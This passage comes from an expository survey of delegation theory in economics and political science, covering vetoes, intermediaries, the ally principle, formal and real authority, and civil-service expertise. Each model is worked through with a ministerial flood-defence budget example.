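Legislatures face the same choice when they handle bills from expert committees. Under an *open rule*, the full chamber may amend a committee's bill. Under a *closed rule*, it must accept the bill unchanged or keep the existing law. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel analysed both rules in 1987 for a committee that knows more than the chamber and has different preferences. Under an open rule the bill is only advice, and the chamber's loss is 0.031 when the bias is 0.1. A closed rule gives the chamber only a veto, but its loss is 0.015 in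 the equilibrium with the large jumps. Members may therefore gain by giving up their right to amend, even though they will want to amend many of the bills they receive. Gilligan and Krehbiel also argued that a closed rule gives the committee more reason to study its subject.

A principal who can choose the default does much better. Mylovanov (2004) proves the Veto-Power Principle, which states that with a suitable default, a veto can produce any outcome that the principal could obtain by committing to a rule. In the example, she should make the default £90 million. When the official wants less than that, he proposes the figure he wants, and she approves it because £90 million would be further from the right budget. When he wants more, she refuses and he gets £90 million. The outcome is the same as under the best cap, with a loss of 0.0087.

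Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes Dessein's conclusion for a different kind of decision. In his model, an official may have a poor project that he would carry out if free to, but would drop if the principal could veto it. If poor projects are common enough, a veto is better than delegation for any difference in preferences the model allows. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, study an agent whose preferences do not depend on the state, such as an official who always wants the largest scheme. They find that a veto is part of the best arrangement if the principal is more averse than the agent to the risks of leaving the status quo.

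### Intermediaries

A minister could instead give the budget to an intermediary whose preferences lie between hers and the official's, such as a senior civil servant. The intermediary would ask the official for advice and then decide. Dessein identifies cases in which this is the minister's best choice. The intermediary would overspend less than the official, and would get better advice than the minister because his aims are closer to the official's.

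Suppose the official wants to spend £30 million too much and the intermediary £15 million too much. The official can credibly send the intermediary one of two messages, whereas he could tell the minister nothing credible. The minister's loss is 0.043 from the vagueness of this advice plus 0.0225 from the intermediary's bias, or 0.066 in all. This is a smaller loss than from deciding alone or delegating fully, but the £70 million cap reduces it further.

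If the official is less biased, appointing an intermediary harms the minister more through lost information than it helps her by reducing overspending. Suppose she picks an intermediary whose bias is smaller than the official's bias, b, by a small amount d. Her loss from overspending falls by about 2b × d, but vaguer advice adds a loss of about d/3. The intermediary therefore helps her only if b is above 1/6, or about £17 million.

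The intermediary may also undo the arrangement by delegating the decision to the official. In the example, he loses 0.043 if he takes the official's advice but only 0.0225 if he lets the official decide. Unless the minister forbids it, he will let the official set the budget, and she will be back to full delegation with a bias of £30 million.

An intermediary without authority can help a little. Goltsman and colleagues study a neutral mediator who hears the official in private and makes a recommendation that the minister may ignore. A mediator who only passed on what he heard would add nothing. The best mediator sometimes recommends a low figure whatever the official has told him. This makes exaggeration less rewarding, so the official reveals more, and the extra information outweighs the noise. The minister's loss is then b(1 − b)/3. With a bias of £10 million, the loss is 0.030, compared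 with 0.031 from direct advice. With a bias of £30 million, it is 0.070, compared with 0.083.

### Ruling options out without giving up the decision

A minister who cannot promise to leave the official's choice alone may still be able to commit to not choosing certain budgets. Kolotilin, Li and Li study this weaker form of commitment in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (2013). The principal excludes some decisions in advance, hears the agent's advice, and then chooses freely among the rest. Their main example is university tenure. A university could respond to a department's recommendation by raising a lecturer's pay or postponing the decision, but it commits to either granting tenure or ending the appointment. Firms similarly set up their software to prevent managers from entering certain transactions.

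For a bias of £10 million, the best list is £10, £30, £50, £70 and £90 million. If the official recommends £50 million, the minister infers that the right figure is between £30 million and £50 million, so she would like to set £40 million. But she has excluded that figure from the list, and £30 million is no closer to it than £50 million, so she may as well follow his recommendation. If £40 million were still available, she would choose it, and he would exaggerate because he expected her to do so. Her loss is 0.011, compared with 0.031 from ordinary advice.

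A longer list of options can be worse for the decision-maker than a shorter one, even if she could still follow every recommendation on it. To keep herself from switching to a neighbouring option, she may have to place the options so awkwardly that there is one the official almost never recommends. The remaining options then fit the facts less well than those on a shorter list would.

Kolotilin and colleagues find that limited authority beats full delegation once the bias exceeds about 0.197. With a bias of £30 million, she should keep only two options open to herself, £34 million and £66 million. Her loss is then 0.058, close to the 0.054 from the best cap, which requires much more commitment.

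| Arrangement | Loss, bias of £10 million | Loss, bias of £30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding uninformed | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Asking for advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Advice through the best mediator | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Delegating to an intermediary with half the bias | 0.018 | 0.066 |
| Veto with a £50 million default | 0.015 (large jumps) | at most 0.083 |
| Limited authority | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Full delegation | 0.010 | 0.090 |
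| Best cap | 0.009 | 0.054 |

### Promises kept for the sake of the future

A boss who can always overrule her subordinates can delegate only informally, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority In Organizations*. She may still keep a promise not to overrule them if breaking it would hurt her later. In Alonso and Matouschek's model of relational delegation, one principal faces a new agent in each period, and everybody learns the state after she has decided. If she breaks the arrangement by overruling an agent, later agents stop trusting her, and she gets only ordinary advice from then on.

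Under a cap, the minister's greatest temptation is to cut b from a budget, which would save her b² this year. Let δ be the weight she gives to next year relative to this one, including the chance that she will still be in post. She keeps her word if

b² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (loss from advice − loss from the cap).

If the official's bias is £10 million, the minister gains 0.010 by breaking her word and loses 0.022 a year from lost trust, so she keeps her word if δ is at least 0.31. With a bias of £30 million, she gains 0.090 and loses only 0.029 a year, so δ must be at least 0.75. A minister with a δ of 0.7 could therefore promise a cap to the first official but not to the second, although a cap makes the most difference with the second.

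A principal patient enough to resist making a cut of b can use the same cap as one with unlimited commitment. A less patient principal must offer a menu of separate decisions, spaced so that the cuts that tempt her are small enough to resist. Alonso and Matouschek give the example of a dean who lets a department make two junior appointments or one senior one, but will not let it switch to three junior ones if the junior candidates turn out to be strong. They also prove that delegation without limits is never the best relational arrangement. This result fits the investment rules of many firms, where lower-level managers decide on small projects and senior managers on large ones.

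### Officials who overstep their limits

Agents can also break rules. In Gailmard (2002), *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, a legislature limits what an official may do, and he can exceed those limits, though doing so has some downside for him. Perhaps surprisingly, Gailmard finds that officials want overstepping to be difficult, while legislators want it to be relatively easy, because how easy it is affects how much discretion the legislature grants.

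The budget example shows how this can happen, though its details are simpler than Gailmard's. Suppose the official has a bias of £10 million and the limit is £50 million. For each £10 million he spends above the limit, trouble with auditors adds 0.02 to his loss. This is just enough to cancel his wish to overspend, so whenever the right budget is above £50 million, he spends exactly that amount. The minister's expected loss is 0.0043, half what it would be under the best unbreakable cap. The official's expected loss, including the trouble with auditors, is about 0.030, compared with only 0.003 under an unbreakable cap of £90 million. He would rather have an unbreakable limit, because the minister would then have to set it higher.

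The example works only if the penalty rises steadily with the overspend and happens to match the bias. Without a penalty, the limit would have no effect, and she would be delegating fully.

Gailmard's legislature can also use its own resources to investigate the matter before it delegates. The further the official's preferences are from its own, the more it investigates, and because it then knows more, it delegates less.

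## Models of agent choice: the ally principle and its exceptions

A minister can often choose which official runs a programme, and a legislature can choose between agencies. The usual advice is the *ally principle*, a name political scientists give to two claims. The first is that the principal should pick the agent whose preferences are closest to her own. The second is that she should give closer agents more discretion. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, treats selection and discretion as separate problems, because a principal may have to give a distant agent more discretion than a close one and still prefer the close one.

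Both claims hold in the standard model, where a more biased official gets a lower cap and leaves the minister with a larger loss. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that the claim about selection also holds for yes-or-no decisions if the candidates have the same information. Suppose the minister would approve a flood barrier if it had at least a 60% chance of being good, while one official would approve it at 50% and another at 40%. Both officials would approve barriers with a chance between 50% and 60%, which the minister would reject. The second official would also approve barriers with a chance between 40% and 50%, which are even worse for the minister.

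*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) models an agent choosing between two projects and finds that the principal should give him more discretion when their payoffs are more correlated. Her best rule sets a cutoff for a project's value to her. If their payoffs are uncorrelated, the cutoff is the value of an average project. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about a third of a standard deviation below the average, so the agent has more room to choose the project he likes.

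### A legislature that could write the policy itself

*Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) applies these ideas to the US Congress. In its model, a legislative committee first reports a bill on a subject it knows something about. The full chamber then either writes a detailed law itself or delegates to an executive agency and limits how far the agency can move policy. If the chamber delegates, the president appoints the agency's head, and the agency then learns the state and chooses a policy within the limits.

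A chamber that refuses to delegate must rely on its own committees, whose members often want different policies from the chamber as a whole. Epstein and O'Halloran call their approach "transaction cost politics", after the theory that a firm decides whether to make a part or buy it by comparing the costs of each. Congress similarly compares the faults of an agency with those of its own committees, so it may delegate to an agency it distrusts if legislating through the committees would be worse.

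Their opening example is the closing of military bases. After the Vietnam War the executive closed nearly five hundred bases, and many members of Congress believed it had singled out Democratic districts. In 1976 Congress required an environmental study before any closure, which stopped closures for twelve years. By the late 1980s many members wanted to save money by closing some bases, but it was hard to pass a law that named specific ones. When a House committee proposed closing a base on Staten Island in 1990, the local representative saved it by warning colleagues that theirs could be next.

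The Defense Department knew most about the bases, but the Democratic majority in Congress feared that it would choose which ones to close for partisan reasons. In 1988, Congress gave the choice to an independent commission and allowed no more than half of the commission's staff to have worked for the department. The defense secretary and Congress could reject the commission's list but not amend it. The commission recommended closing 86 bases, and the list took effect. Congress had also required in advance that the savings from a closure cover its cost within six years. The representative who added this condition had a local base that still contained unexploded Confederate shells, and cleaning it up would have used decades of savings.

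Suppose, in the flood-defence example, that a committee knows the right budget but wants £10 million more than the chamber does. If the chamber writes the law on the committee's advice, its expected loss is 0.031. Delegating to an agency under the best cap gives a smaller loss as long as the agency's bias is below about £20.6 million, so the chamber should delegate even to an agency with twice the committee's bias. Above that figure, it should write the law itself. Greater conflict with the executive therefore reduces delegation, and Epstein and O'Halloran expect less delegation when the president belongs to the other party.

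Conflict inside the legislature increases delegation. If the committee's bias is £20 million, its advice is vaguer, so the chamber should accept an agency with a bias of up to about £33 million.

Uncertainty also increases delegation. If the chamber knows that the right budget lies between £40 million and £60 million, it should delegate only to an agency with a bias below £10 million. Greater uncertainty also widens the range of budgets the agency chooses from. If the right budget could be anything up to £100 million, an agency with a bias of £5 million gets a cap of £95 million and in practice chooses between £5 million and £95 million. With the narrower range of £40 million to £60 million, the same agency gets a cap of £55 million and chooses between £45 million and £55 million.

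### What the principle assumes

The claim about selection explains why Bendor and Meirowitz found so few results that depend on risk aversion. Of two fully informed officials, the closer one gives the minister a better result in every state, so she does not have to weigh good outcomes against bad ones. The argument requires only that her loss grows with distance. It also holds for a policy with several parts, such as money for both flood walls and pumps, as long as she ranks officials by how much she would lose from the combination each one wants.

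According to Jo's summary, Bendor and Meirowitz found that the ally principle holds when agents are fully informed, but can fail when they are not or when their capacities differ.

Suppose the right budget is equally likely to be £10 million above or below the officials' estimate. The minister's loss is the squared error, but she counts a shortfall three times as heavily as an excess because a shortfall leads to flooded houses. The officials count both equally. An unbiased official sets the budget at his estimate, which gives the minister an expected loss of 0.020. An official who wants to spend £5 million more than he thinks necessary sets it £5 million above his estimate. This adds a safety margin and reduces her expected loss to 0.015. If both officials knew the exact figure, her loss would be zero with the unbiased official and 0.0025 with the biased one.

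An official who shared the minister's fear of shortfalls would add the £5 million himself. So when officials are unsure of the facts, she should look for one who shares her attitude to risk as well as her view of the ideal budget.

Bendor and Meirowitz found that surprisingly many results depend on another standard assumption, that uncertainty is the same for every policy. In the budget example, a single unknown number determines how well every budget would work, so an official who learns it can always get the result he wants. If each flood scheme had its own unknown risks, an official who had studied one would know little about the others, and the minister would gain less by letting him choose among them.

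### Knowledge against closeness

Suppose the minister can choose between two officials. One wants exactly what she wants but can tell only whether the right budget is above or below £50 million. The other knows the exact figure but wants £10 million more. The ally sets either £25 million or £75 million, the middle of the half he has identified, and her expected loss is

(1/2)²/12 = 1/48 ≈ 0.021.

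Her loss with the expert is 0.010, so she should choose him. She should prefer a fully informed official as long as his bias is below about £14.4 million, or £16.3 million if she can impose the best cap. If the ally can tell which quarter of the scale the right budget lies in, her loss with the ally falls to 0.005, and an uncapped expert is better only if his bias is below £7.2 million.

Greater knowledge does not always make a biased agent more useful, though. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* finds that a better-informed agent never harms a principal who remains free to decide for herself, but may harm one who has to delegate. Suppose a flood barrier has a 45% chance of being good. An official who approves any barrier with at least a 50% chance refuses it, as the minister wants. If he then studies the site, his estimate moves to 35% or 55%,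 with equal probability. At 55% he approves, although the minister would still refuse. The study makes his estimate more accurate, but it changes his decision only when he approves a barrier she does not want.

Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, find that a principal may even prefer a less informed agent, whom they call an amateur, to an expert. Suppose the right budget is £40 million, £44 million or £60 million, each equally likely, and officials always want £8 million more. The minister would like to permit only £42 million, for the two lower needs, and £60 million, for the high one. But an expert who sees a need of £44 million wants £52 million, which is closer to £60 million, so he takes £60 million. An amateur who cannot tell £40 million from £44 million expects a need of £42 million, so he wants £50 million and takes £42 million. Even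 if the minister adjusts the permitted budgets to suit the expert, her loss is about a third higher with him than with the amateur, though both losses are tiny.

An official must also use the information he has. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) shows that a principal may benefit from delegating to an extremely overconfident agent, but should never delegate to an extremely underconfident one who is biased on average. Suppose an official's information is correct 80% of the time and otherwise worthless, and his bias is £10 million. If he judges the information's reliability correctly, the minister's expected loss from full delegation is 0.040. If he believes it is always correct, her loss is 0.043. If he believes it is always worthless, he sets £60 million every time and her loss is 0.093, which is more than if she set £50 million herself.

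### Agencies that struggle to comply

An official who knows the right budget may still be unable to keep to it. In *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform*, Huber and McCarty (2004) model governments with weak administrations and find that when capacity is low, officials have less incentive to comply with the law and standard principles of delegation no longer hold.

Suppose the minister wants to spend £40 million, the official wants to spend £80 million, and the penalty for exceeding the legal limit is as bad for the official as missing his preferred budget by £40 million. If the official controls spending exactly, he will obey a limit of £40 million, and the minister gets what she wants.

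Now suppose that his department keeps poor accounts, so that spending ends up £10 million above or below his plan, with equal probability. To be sure of obeying a limit of £40 million, he would have to plan for £30 million, which is £50 million less than he wants. He would rather plan for £80 million and accept the penalty. With a limit of £60 million, he has to plan for £50 million to be safe, which is just worth his while. If the minister lowers the limit to £50 million, he plans for £60 million and takes an even chance of being penalised, so the tighter limit raises his average spending by £10 million.

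An official in the same department who wants £90 million will comply reliably only if the limit is £70 million. The minister should therefore give more discretion to the official whose preferences are further from hers, contrary to the claim about discretion. She still prefers the closer official, because his spending averages £50 million rather than £60 million. Jo reports the same pattern in Huber and McCarty's model, where the legislature gives a distant agency more discretion but would choose the ally if it could.

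### Several informed officials

*Delegation in Teams* (Arve and Honryo, 2025) studies a principal whose agents each know one part of the state. Whoever makes the decision asks the others for advice, which they give through cheap talk. How much they reveal depends on how far their preferences are from the decision-maker's.

Suppose the right budget is the sum of the needs on three rivers, and the need on each river could be anything from nothing to £100 million. One official knows the need on the Avon, another the need on the Severn and a third the need on the Trent. They want the total to be £5 million, £10 million and £20 million higher, respectively, than the minister does.

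| Who decides | Loss from the decider's bias | Loss from vague advice | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avon official (bias of £5 million) | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.062 |
| Severn official (bias of £10 million) | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.057 |
| Trent official (bias of £20 million) | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.114 |
| The minister | 0 | 0.108 | 0.108 |

The minister should choose the Severn official, even though the Avon official is her closest ally. The Severn official's preferences lie between those of the other two, so the Trent official has less reason to exaggerate to him than to the Avon official. The minister gains more from the Trent official's better advice than she loses from the extra overspending.

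This exception requires at least three informed agents. If there are only two and their information is equally important, the gap between their biases and the loss from vague advice are the same whichever one decides, so the minister should choose the less biased one if she delegates at all. A more biased official can still be the better choice if he knows about a river whose needs are much more uncertain, because whoever decides makes full use of his own information.

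The exception also has limits when there are many agents. Arve and Honryo prove that if all the agents are biased in the same direction but by different amounts, the most biased is never the best choice. That agent overspends the most and is badly placed to get honest advice. In the three-river example, the closest official is the best choice if every bias is above £25 million and the biases are not too far apart, because overspending then matters more than vague advice.

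The number of agents also affects whether the minister should delegate at all. Officials with the same bias have no reason to mislead one another, so whichever one she delegates to can use everything they know. She should not delegate without a cap to a single official whose bias is above £28.9 million, but if he is one of four with the same bias, the limit rises to about £57.7 million. Officials with opposite biases disagree with each other more than with the minister. If one of two wants £10 million more than she does and the other £10 million less, she loses 0.062 by asking both for advice and 0.071 by letting either decide, so she does better to keep the decision, though she would delegate if she had only one of them.

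### Agency heads and their staff

Ministers and legislatures usually delegate to organisations, and the person they appoint does not fully control what the organisation does. In Jo's model, an agency's head and his subordinate both know the state of the world. The subordinate chooses a policy first. The head can change it, but only with some time and effort, so he leaves it alone if it is close to what he wants.

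Suppose career staff want to spend £20 million more than the minister does, and a head will intervene only if the budget they set is more than £10 million away from the one he wants. If the minister appoints a head who agrees with her, the staff will set the budget £10 million above her ideal, the most he will accept without intervening. If she appoints a head who wants to spend £10 million less than she does, the staff will set exactly the budget she wants. So a head biased in the opposite direction from his staff serves her better than an ally. Jo proves that whenever the staff's preferences differ from the principal's, a principal who can appoint anyone as head will choose someone whose preferences differ from her own.

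In the same model, a change of head may make no difference. Any head who wants between £10 million and £30 million more than the minister will accept what the staff want, so replacing one such head with another leaves the budget unchanged. The harder it is to overrule staff, the wider this range becomes. Jo suggests this may explain why policy can remain stable for long periods while governments change.

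To offset the staff's bias through her choice of head, the minister must know both what the staff want and how readily the head would overrule them. Suppose she appoints the head who wants £10 million less than she does, and the staff turn out to agree with her. If he is as reluctant to overrule them as she expected, they will set the budget she wants and he will leave it alone. But if he intervenes over any difference above £2 million, the budget will be £8 million too low. An ally who intervened at the same threshold would have kept it within £2 million of her ideal.

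### Otherwise equal agents

Despite most of these objections, the claim about selection still holds for agents who are otherwise equal. If two officials know everything relevant, can carry out their plans and need nobody else's advice or cooperation, the one who wants a budget closer to the minister's is never worse for her. If neither is fully informed, this holds only if they also share her attitude to the risk of spending too little or too much. The agencies in Huber and McCarty's model don't meet these conditions, but the legislature still prefers an ally. The objections from Arve and Honryo and from Jo are stronger because in their models the minister has to consider how the person she chooses will deal with other people.

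The claim about discretion is weaker, even for fully informed agents. Anesi and Seidmann find that it can fail for small changes in bias when there are only a few possible states. Suppose the right budget is either £40 million or £60 million, with equal probability. If the official's bias is at most £10 million, the minister can permit only those two figures, and he will choose the right one. If his bias is £15 million, he would always choose £60 million from that pair, so she should permit £45 million and £65 million instead. At £18 million, the best pair is £48 million and £68 million. The official still has two options £20 million apart, but both are larger because his bias is larger. The minister should set the budget herself, at £50 million, only when his bias passes £20 million.

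A minister may rarely find two candidates who differ only in bias. For example, the official who cares most about flood defence may also be the one who has made the effort to learn about it.

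## Models of expertise: discretion as payment for learning

In most of the models so far, the official gets his knowledge without effort. A real official has to inspect the river banks, which takes time he could spend on something else. Whether he does it depends on what he will be able to do with his findings, so a minister who sets his discretion also influences how much he will know.

### Formal and real authority

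*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A minister who knows too little to question her official's recommendations has only formal authority.

In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look the same at first. Some would be disastrous, so neither will pick one blindly. Each can search for information, and more effort makes the search more likely to reveal what every project is worth. If the principal has kept the right to decide and her search succeeds, she picks her favourite. If only the agent's search succeeds, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it. If both searches fail, they undertake no project. Experimenters later built laboratory games on this model.

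Suppose the projects are sites for a flood barrier. The minister's best site is worth 1 to her, and the official's best site is worth 1 to him. There is an even chance that these are the same site, and if they differ, each person's best site is worth nothing to the other. The official's search matters only when the minister's fails, because once she knows the facts she will choose her own favourite whatever he recommends. If her search succeeds with probability E, each percentage point he adds to his own chance of success is worth only 0.01 × (1 − E) to him, so he stops looking as E approaches 1.

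If she delegates, the same percentage point is worth 0.01 × (1 − E/2). He gets his favourite site whenever his search succeeds. If his fails and hers succeeds, she tells him her favourite and he builds there, which suits him half the time.

Suppose succeeding with probability e takes the official 0.625e² in effort, and succeeding with probability E takes the minister, who is busier, E². If the minister keeps the decision, her search succeeds 37.5% of the time and his 50%. If she delegates, his success rate rises to 75% and hers falls to 12.5%, because she has less use for information. After subtracting her effort, she gains 0.39 in both cases, so his extra effort exactly makes up for her loss of control. If the chance that they favour the same site is 60%, she gains 0.46 by delegating and 0.43 by keeping the decision. If it is 40%, she gains 0.32 by delegating and 0.35 by keeping it.

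In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer supervision makes the agent work less. Nobody knows the right project until someone has looked for it, and the principal's search makes the agent's redundant. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with auditing, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes, and more checking improves behaviour.

A minister who wants to keep the right to decide and still encourage her official has to convince him that she will seldom overrule him. Being visibly overworked would convince him, but a promise to take her afternoons off would not. Aghion and Tirole prove that, in their model, the best organisation always gives a boss so many subordinates that the last one would lose the organisation money if adding him did not make the others work harder. Short deadlines have a similar effect to overwork. A boss who deals with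 many subordinates can also build a reputation for overruling them only when a lot is at stake.

Formal authority also affects what the official tells her before either of them searches. Suppose he already has a shortlist of promising sites that would make her search easier. If she has kept the decision, he gains from her success only if the chance that her favourite suits him is higher than the chance that his own search succeeds. In the example, he shares the shortlist when the chance of agreement is 60% and hides it when the chance is 40%. If he holds the right to decide, he always gains by sharing the shortlist, because she can help him but cannot overrule him.

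### Learning that is useful in only one job

Finding a site for one barrier may take a few weeks, but an official may need years to master a whole programme. Gailmard and Patty, in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), start from the fact that much of what he learns is useful only in his present job. Knowing an agency's records system and the details of its rules is worth little to another employer. He therefore takes a risk by learning them, since the legislature may later dismiss him or deny him the discretion to use what he knows. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*.

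The model has two players, a legislature and an official, and two periods. In each period the official sets a policy x, and the outcome is x + s, where the state s averages zero. The legislature's loss is the outcome's distance from zero. The legislature lets the official choose any policy between −D and D, so D measures his discretion, and D = 0 is a fixed rule.

Each official is one of two types, and only he knows which. A *zealot* cares about policy and wants an outcome somewhat above zero. A *slacker* cares only about material reward.

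The legislature sets the official's discretion for the first period. The official then decides whether to become an expert at a cost c. An expert sees the state before setting policy. After the first period, the official can leave for an outside job that pays more than the government does. If he wants to stay, he keeps his job with probability p, which represents the security of his tenure. The legislature then sets discretion for the second period, and it may give an expert more than a non-expert. If the official leaves or loses his job, a newcomer replaces him. A zealot who has left still cares about the outcome.

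The legislature cannot pay officials for learning or punish them for bad outcomes. It also cannot promise in the first period how much discretion it will grant in the second. Gailmard and Patty also assume that learning takes more effort than it could be worth to a zealot in one period but less than it could be worth in two, and that a newly hired zealot will learn if the first one had reason to.

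### A worked example

Suppose the state is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the zealot's ideal outcome is 0.4. Under a fixed rule of zero, the outcome equals the state, so the legislature is always 1 away from its ideal. The zealot is 0.6 away half the time and 1.4 away the other half, so he also loses 1 on average.

Suppose instead that an expert can move policy by up to 1 in either direction. When the state is +1, he sets −0.6 and gets his ideal outcome of 0.4. When the state is −1, he would like to set 1.4, but the limit stops him at 1, so the outcome is zero, the legislature's ideal. Each side is 0.4 from its ideal half the time and loses 0.2 on average.

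Any other limit would be worse for the legislature. If it raised the limit to 1.4, the official would get 0.4 in both states and the legislature's loss would double to 0.4. If it lowered the limit to 0.6, he could not fully correct for a state of −1, and the legislature's loss would also be 0.4. Even with the best limit, the average outcome moves from zero to 0.2. The legislature accepts this *policy drift*, the movement of outcomes towards what the official wants, in return for his expertise.

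Discretion is therefore worth 0.8 a period to a zealot who has learned, and nothing to a slacker. It is also worth nothing to this zealot if he hasn't learned, because the best policy he can set without knowing the state still leaves him 1 away from his ideal on average. Discretion thus rewards the right people even if the legislature can't detect who has made the effort. Gailmard and Patty point out that if nobody could observe learning, discretion would still motivate zealots, but payments for expertise would be useless.

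Suppose learning costs 1, the outside job pays 0.2 more, and discretion is worth 0.8 to a zealot in each of two periods. If he leaves after the first, another zealot may replace him and do the learning. If a quarter of officials are zealots, this possibility is worth 0.2 to him on average, so staying improves his second period by 0.6 rather than 0.8. Subtracting the wage gap leaves 0.4. Adding the 0.8 from the first period gives 1.2, which is more than the cost of learning.

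In general, the most he is willing to pay to learn is

v + p[(1 − z)v − g],

where v is the value of an expert's discretion for one period, z is the share of zealots and g is the wage gap. Each row of the table after the first changes one figure.

| Share of zealots | Chance of keeping the job | Wage gap | Most a zealot will pay to learn | Learns at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 0.2 | 1.20 | Yes |
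| 60% | 100% | 0.2 | 0.92 | No |
| 25% | 25% | 0.2 | 0.90 | No |
| 25% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.90 | No |

This formula applies when newcomers and experienced experts get the same limit. They do in the example because the legislature loses 1 whether a non-expert follows the fixed rule or sets his own policy within the limit. In most other cases, a non-expert with discretion would shift policy towards his own ideal and give the legislature nothing in return. Gailmard and Patty find that the legislature should then give newcomers less discretion than it gives experts.

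### Clerkship and politicised competence

The model has two kinds of equilibrium. In a "regime of clerkship", a phrase Gailmard and Patty take from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, the legislature grants no discretion, nobody learns, and every official leaves after one period. In "politicized competence", zealots learn and try to stay, while slackers learn nothing and leave. With the figures in the first row of the table, the legislature loses 1 in each period under clerkship. Under politicized competence it loses 0.80 in the first period and 0.65 in the second, when more officials are experts.

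The legislature would do better still with *neutral competence*, the ideal of an expert civil service that faithfully carries out any government's wishes. An expert slacker could produce an outcome of zero in both states, because he would have no reason to prefer anything else. But he would have no reason to become an expert, since he does not value discretion and learning does not raise his pay. Only people who care about policy will learn, and they will use what they learn to move policy toward what they want. That matches the legislature's wishes only when a zealot wants exactly what the legislature wants, which Gailmard and Patty regard as unusual.

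Higher pay for everyone would not solve this. If the government paid slightly more than the outside job, slackers would also stay, learn nothing, and occupy posts that new zealots might have filled. In the example, the legislature's second-period loss would rise from 0.65 to 0.80, before counting the larger wage bill. If pay is too low, zealots leave as well, as the last row of the table shows.

In this model, secure tenure is part of the reason civil servants learn, though people often blame it for making them complacent. A zealot who expects to lose his job has less reason to learn because he will have less time to use his expertise. With the other figures as in the first row, he learns only if he has at least an even chance of keeping the job. Tenure alone is not enough, because without discretion he has no reason to learn.

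Even without a binding promise, the legislature will grant discretion to a zealot who has learned, because it would lose 1 under a fixed rule and only 0.2 with a limit of 1. Gailmard and Patty conclude that the legislature could not improve on this result even if it could commit itself in advance. That is true when the discretion it will want to grant is enough to make zealots learn. But suppose learning imposes a loss of 1.3 on a zealot. He will accept a loss of at most 1.2, so nobody learns and the legislature loses 2 over the two periods. If it could promise experienced experts a limit of 1.4, he would accept a loss of up to 1.4 and would learn, and the legislature would lose only 1.5. That promise is not credible, because once he has learned, the legislature will prefer a limit of 1.

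### More zealots, and more extreme ones

Recruiting more people who care about an agency's work can leave the legislature worse off, as the second row of the table shows. When zealots are common, each can leave for better pay and expect another zealot to master the subject. If learning costs 1 and tenure is secure, zealots stop learning once they make up more than half of all officials, and the legislature's loss over the two periods jumps from about 1.0 to 2.

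This effect depends on a zealot caring as much about policy after he leaves as before. It would be weaker if part of what he valued was making the decision himself.

Gailmard and Patty also find that a more extreme official can be easier to motivate, because he suffers more under the restrictions he would otherwise face. In the example, an official whose ideal outcome is 1.8 loses 1.8 under a fixed rule but only 0.9 as an expert with a limit of 1. He therefore gains 0.9 a period by becoming an expert, compared with 0.8 for the official whose ideal outcome is 0.4. The gain does not always rise with extremity, since an official whose ideal outcome is 1 gains only 0.5.

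The legislature has to withhold discretion from officials who have not learned. With a limit of 1 and no expertise, the official who wants 1.8 could cut his loss to 1 just by pushing policy upwards, and learning would reduce it by only another 0.1. The legislature also gains little from motivating him, since it loses 0.9 with him as an expert and 1 with a fixed rule. If his ideal were above 2, it would gain nothing and would give him no discretion. Very large conflicts between the two sides therefore lead back to clerkship. So does a subject with little uncertainty, because an expert would have little to do there even with full discretion.

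### Sharing and eliciting information

Gailmard and Patty's book *Learning While Governing* (2013) adds two problems to the one in their article. An official who has acquired information must then share it with the people he advises, who in the United States may answer to either Congress or the president. Agencies must also elicit information from the industries they regulate. The book discusses these problems alongside the history of the federal civil service, the growth of the president's own staff, and financial regulation by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

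Tummers's (2014) review of *Learning While Governing* describes how Congress replaced a system that rotated jobs by party with one that made dismissal difficult. The book's theory explains why this change would encourage officials to learn, but does not require Congress to have foreseen that effect. The 1883 law that began the change did not itself establish secure tenure. Presidents extended that protection through a series of later orders.

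Tummers objects that officials who do not care about policy may still learn because their colleagues expect it. This would undermine the argument against neutral competence, because a slacker who feared his colleagues' contempt would become an expert without wanting to bend policy. He would still leave for better pay after the first period unless he also valued their respect more than the extra pay.

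### Choosing what to study

Deimen and Szalay study what an official chooses to learn about, whereas the models so far concern how much he learns. This choice can reverse the case for delegation. In their model, the official's ideal decision and the principal's partly coincide, and he can study either. If he will make the decision, he studies his own ideal and then chooses it. If he will only advise, he has a reason to study something useful to both, because he knows the principal will discount advice based on what matters to him. Deimen and Szalay identify the conditions under which he does so and prove that communication is then better than delegation.

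Suppose the official and the minister want the same flood-defence budget on average, but their ideal figures vary with different facts. Each figure has a variance of 1 on some scale, and the correlation between them is 0.8. With squared loss, the minister loses 1 on average if she decides uninformed. If she delegates, the official learns his own ideal exactly and sets the budget there, so his loss is zero and her average loss is 2 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.4.

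If he offered the same knowledge as advice, she would carry out only four-fifths of any change he recommended, so he would exaggerate and his advice would become vague. He could instead find out exactly what she needs and only roughly what he needs. With the right mix of the two kinds of information, his best estimate of his own ideal is also her best estimate of hers once she hears it. She can then follow his advice as given, and he has no reason to exaggerate. Each loses 0.2, so her loss is half what it would be under delegation.

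The official prefers this mix only if his loss from having his advice discounted would exceed 0.2. According to Deimen and Szalay's (2019) lecture slides, *Information, Authority, and Communication in Organizations*, that loss is large when extreme states are fairly common. Communication has an advantage only because it affects what he studies. In *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations*, Deimen and Szalay (2015) find that communication and delegation lead to the same decision when the organisation chooses the official's information for him.

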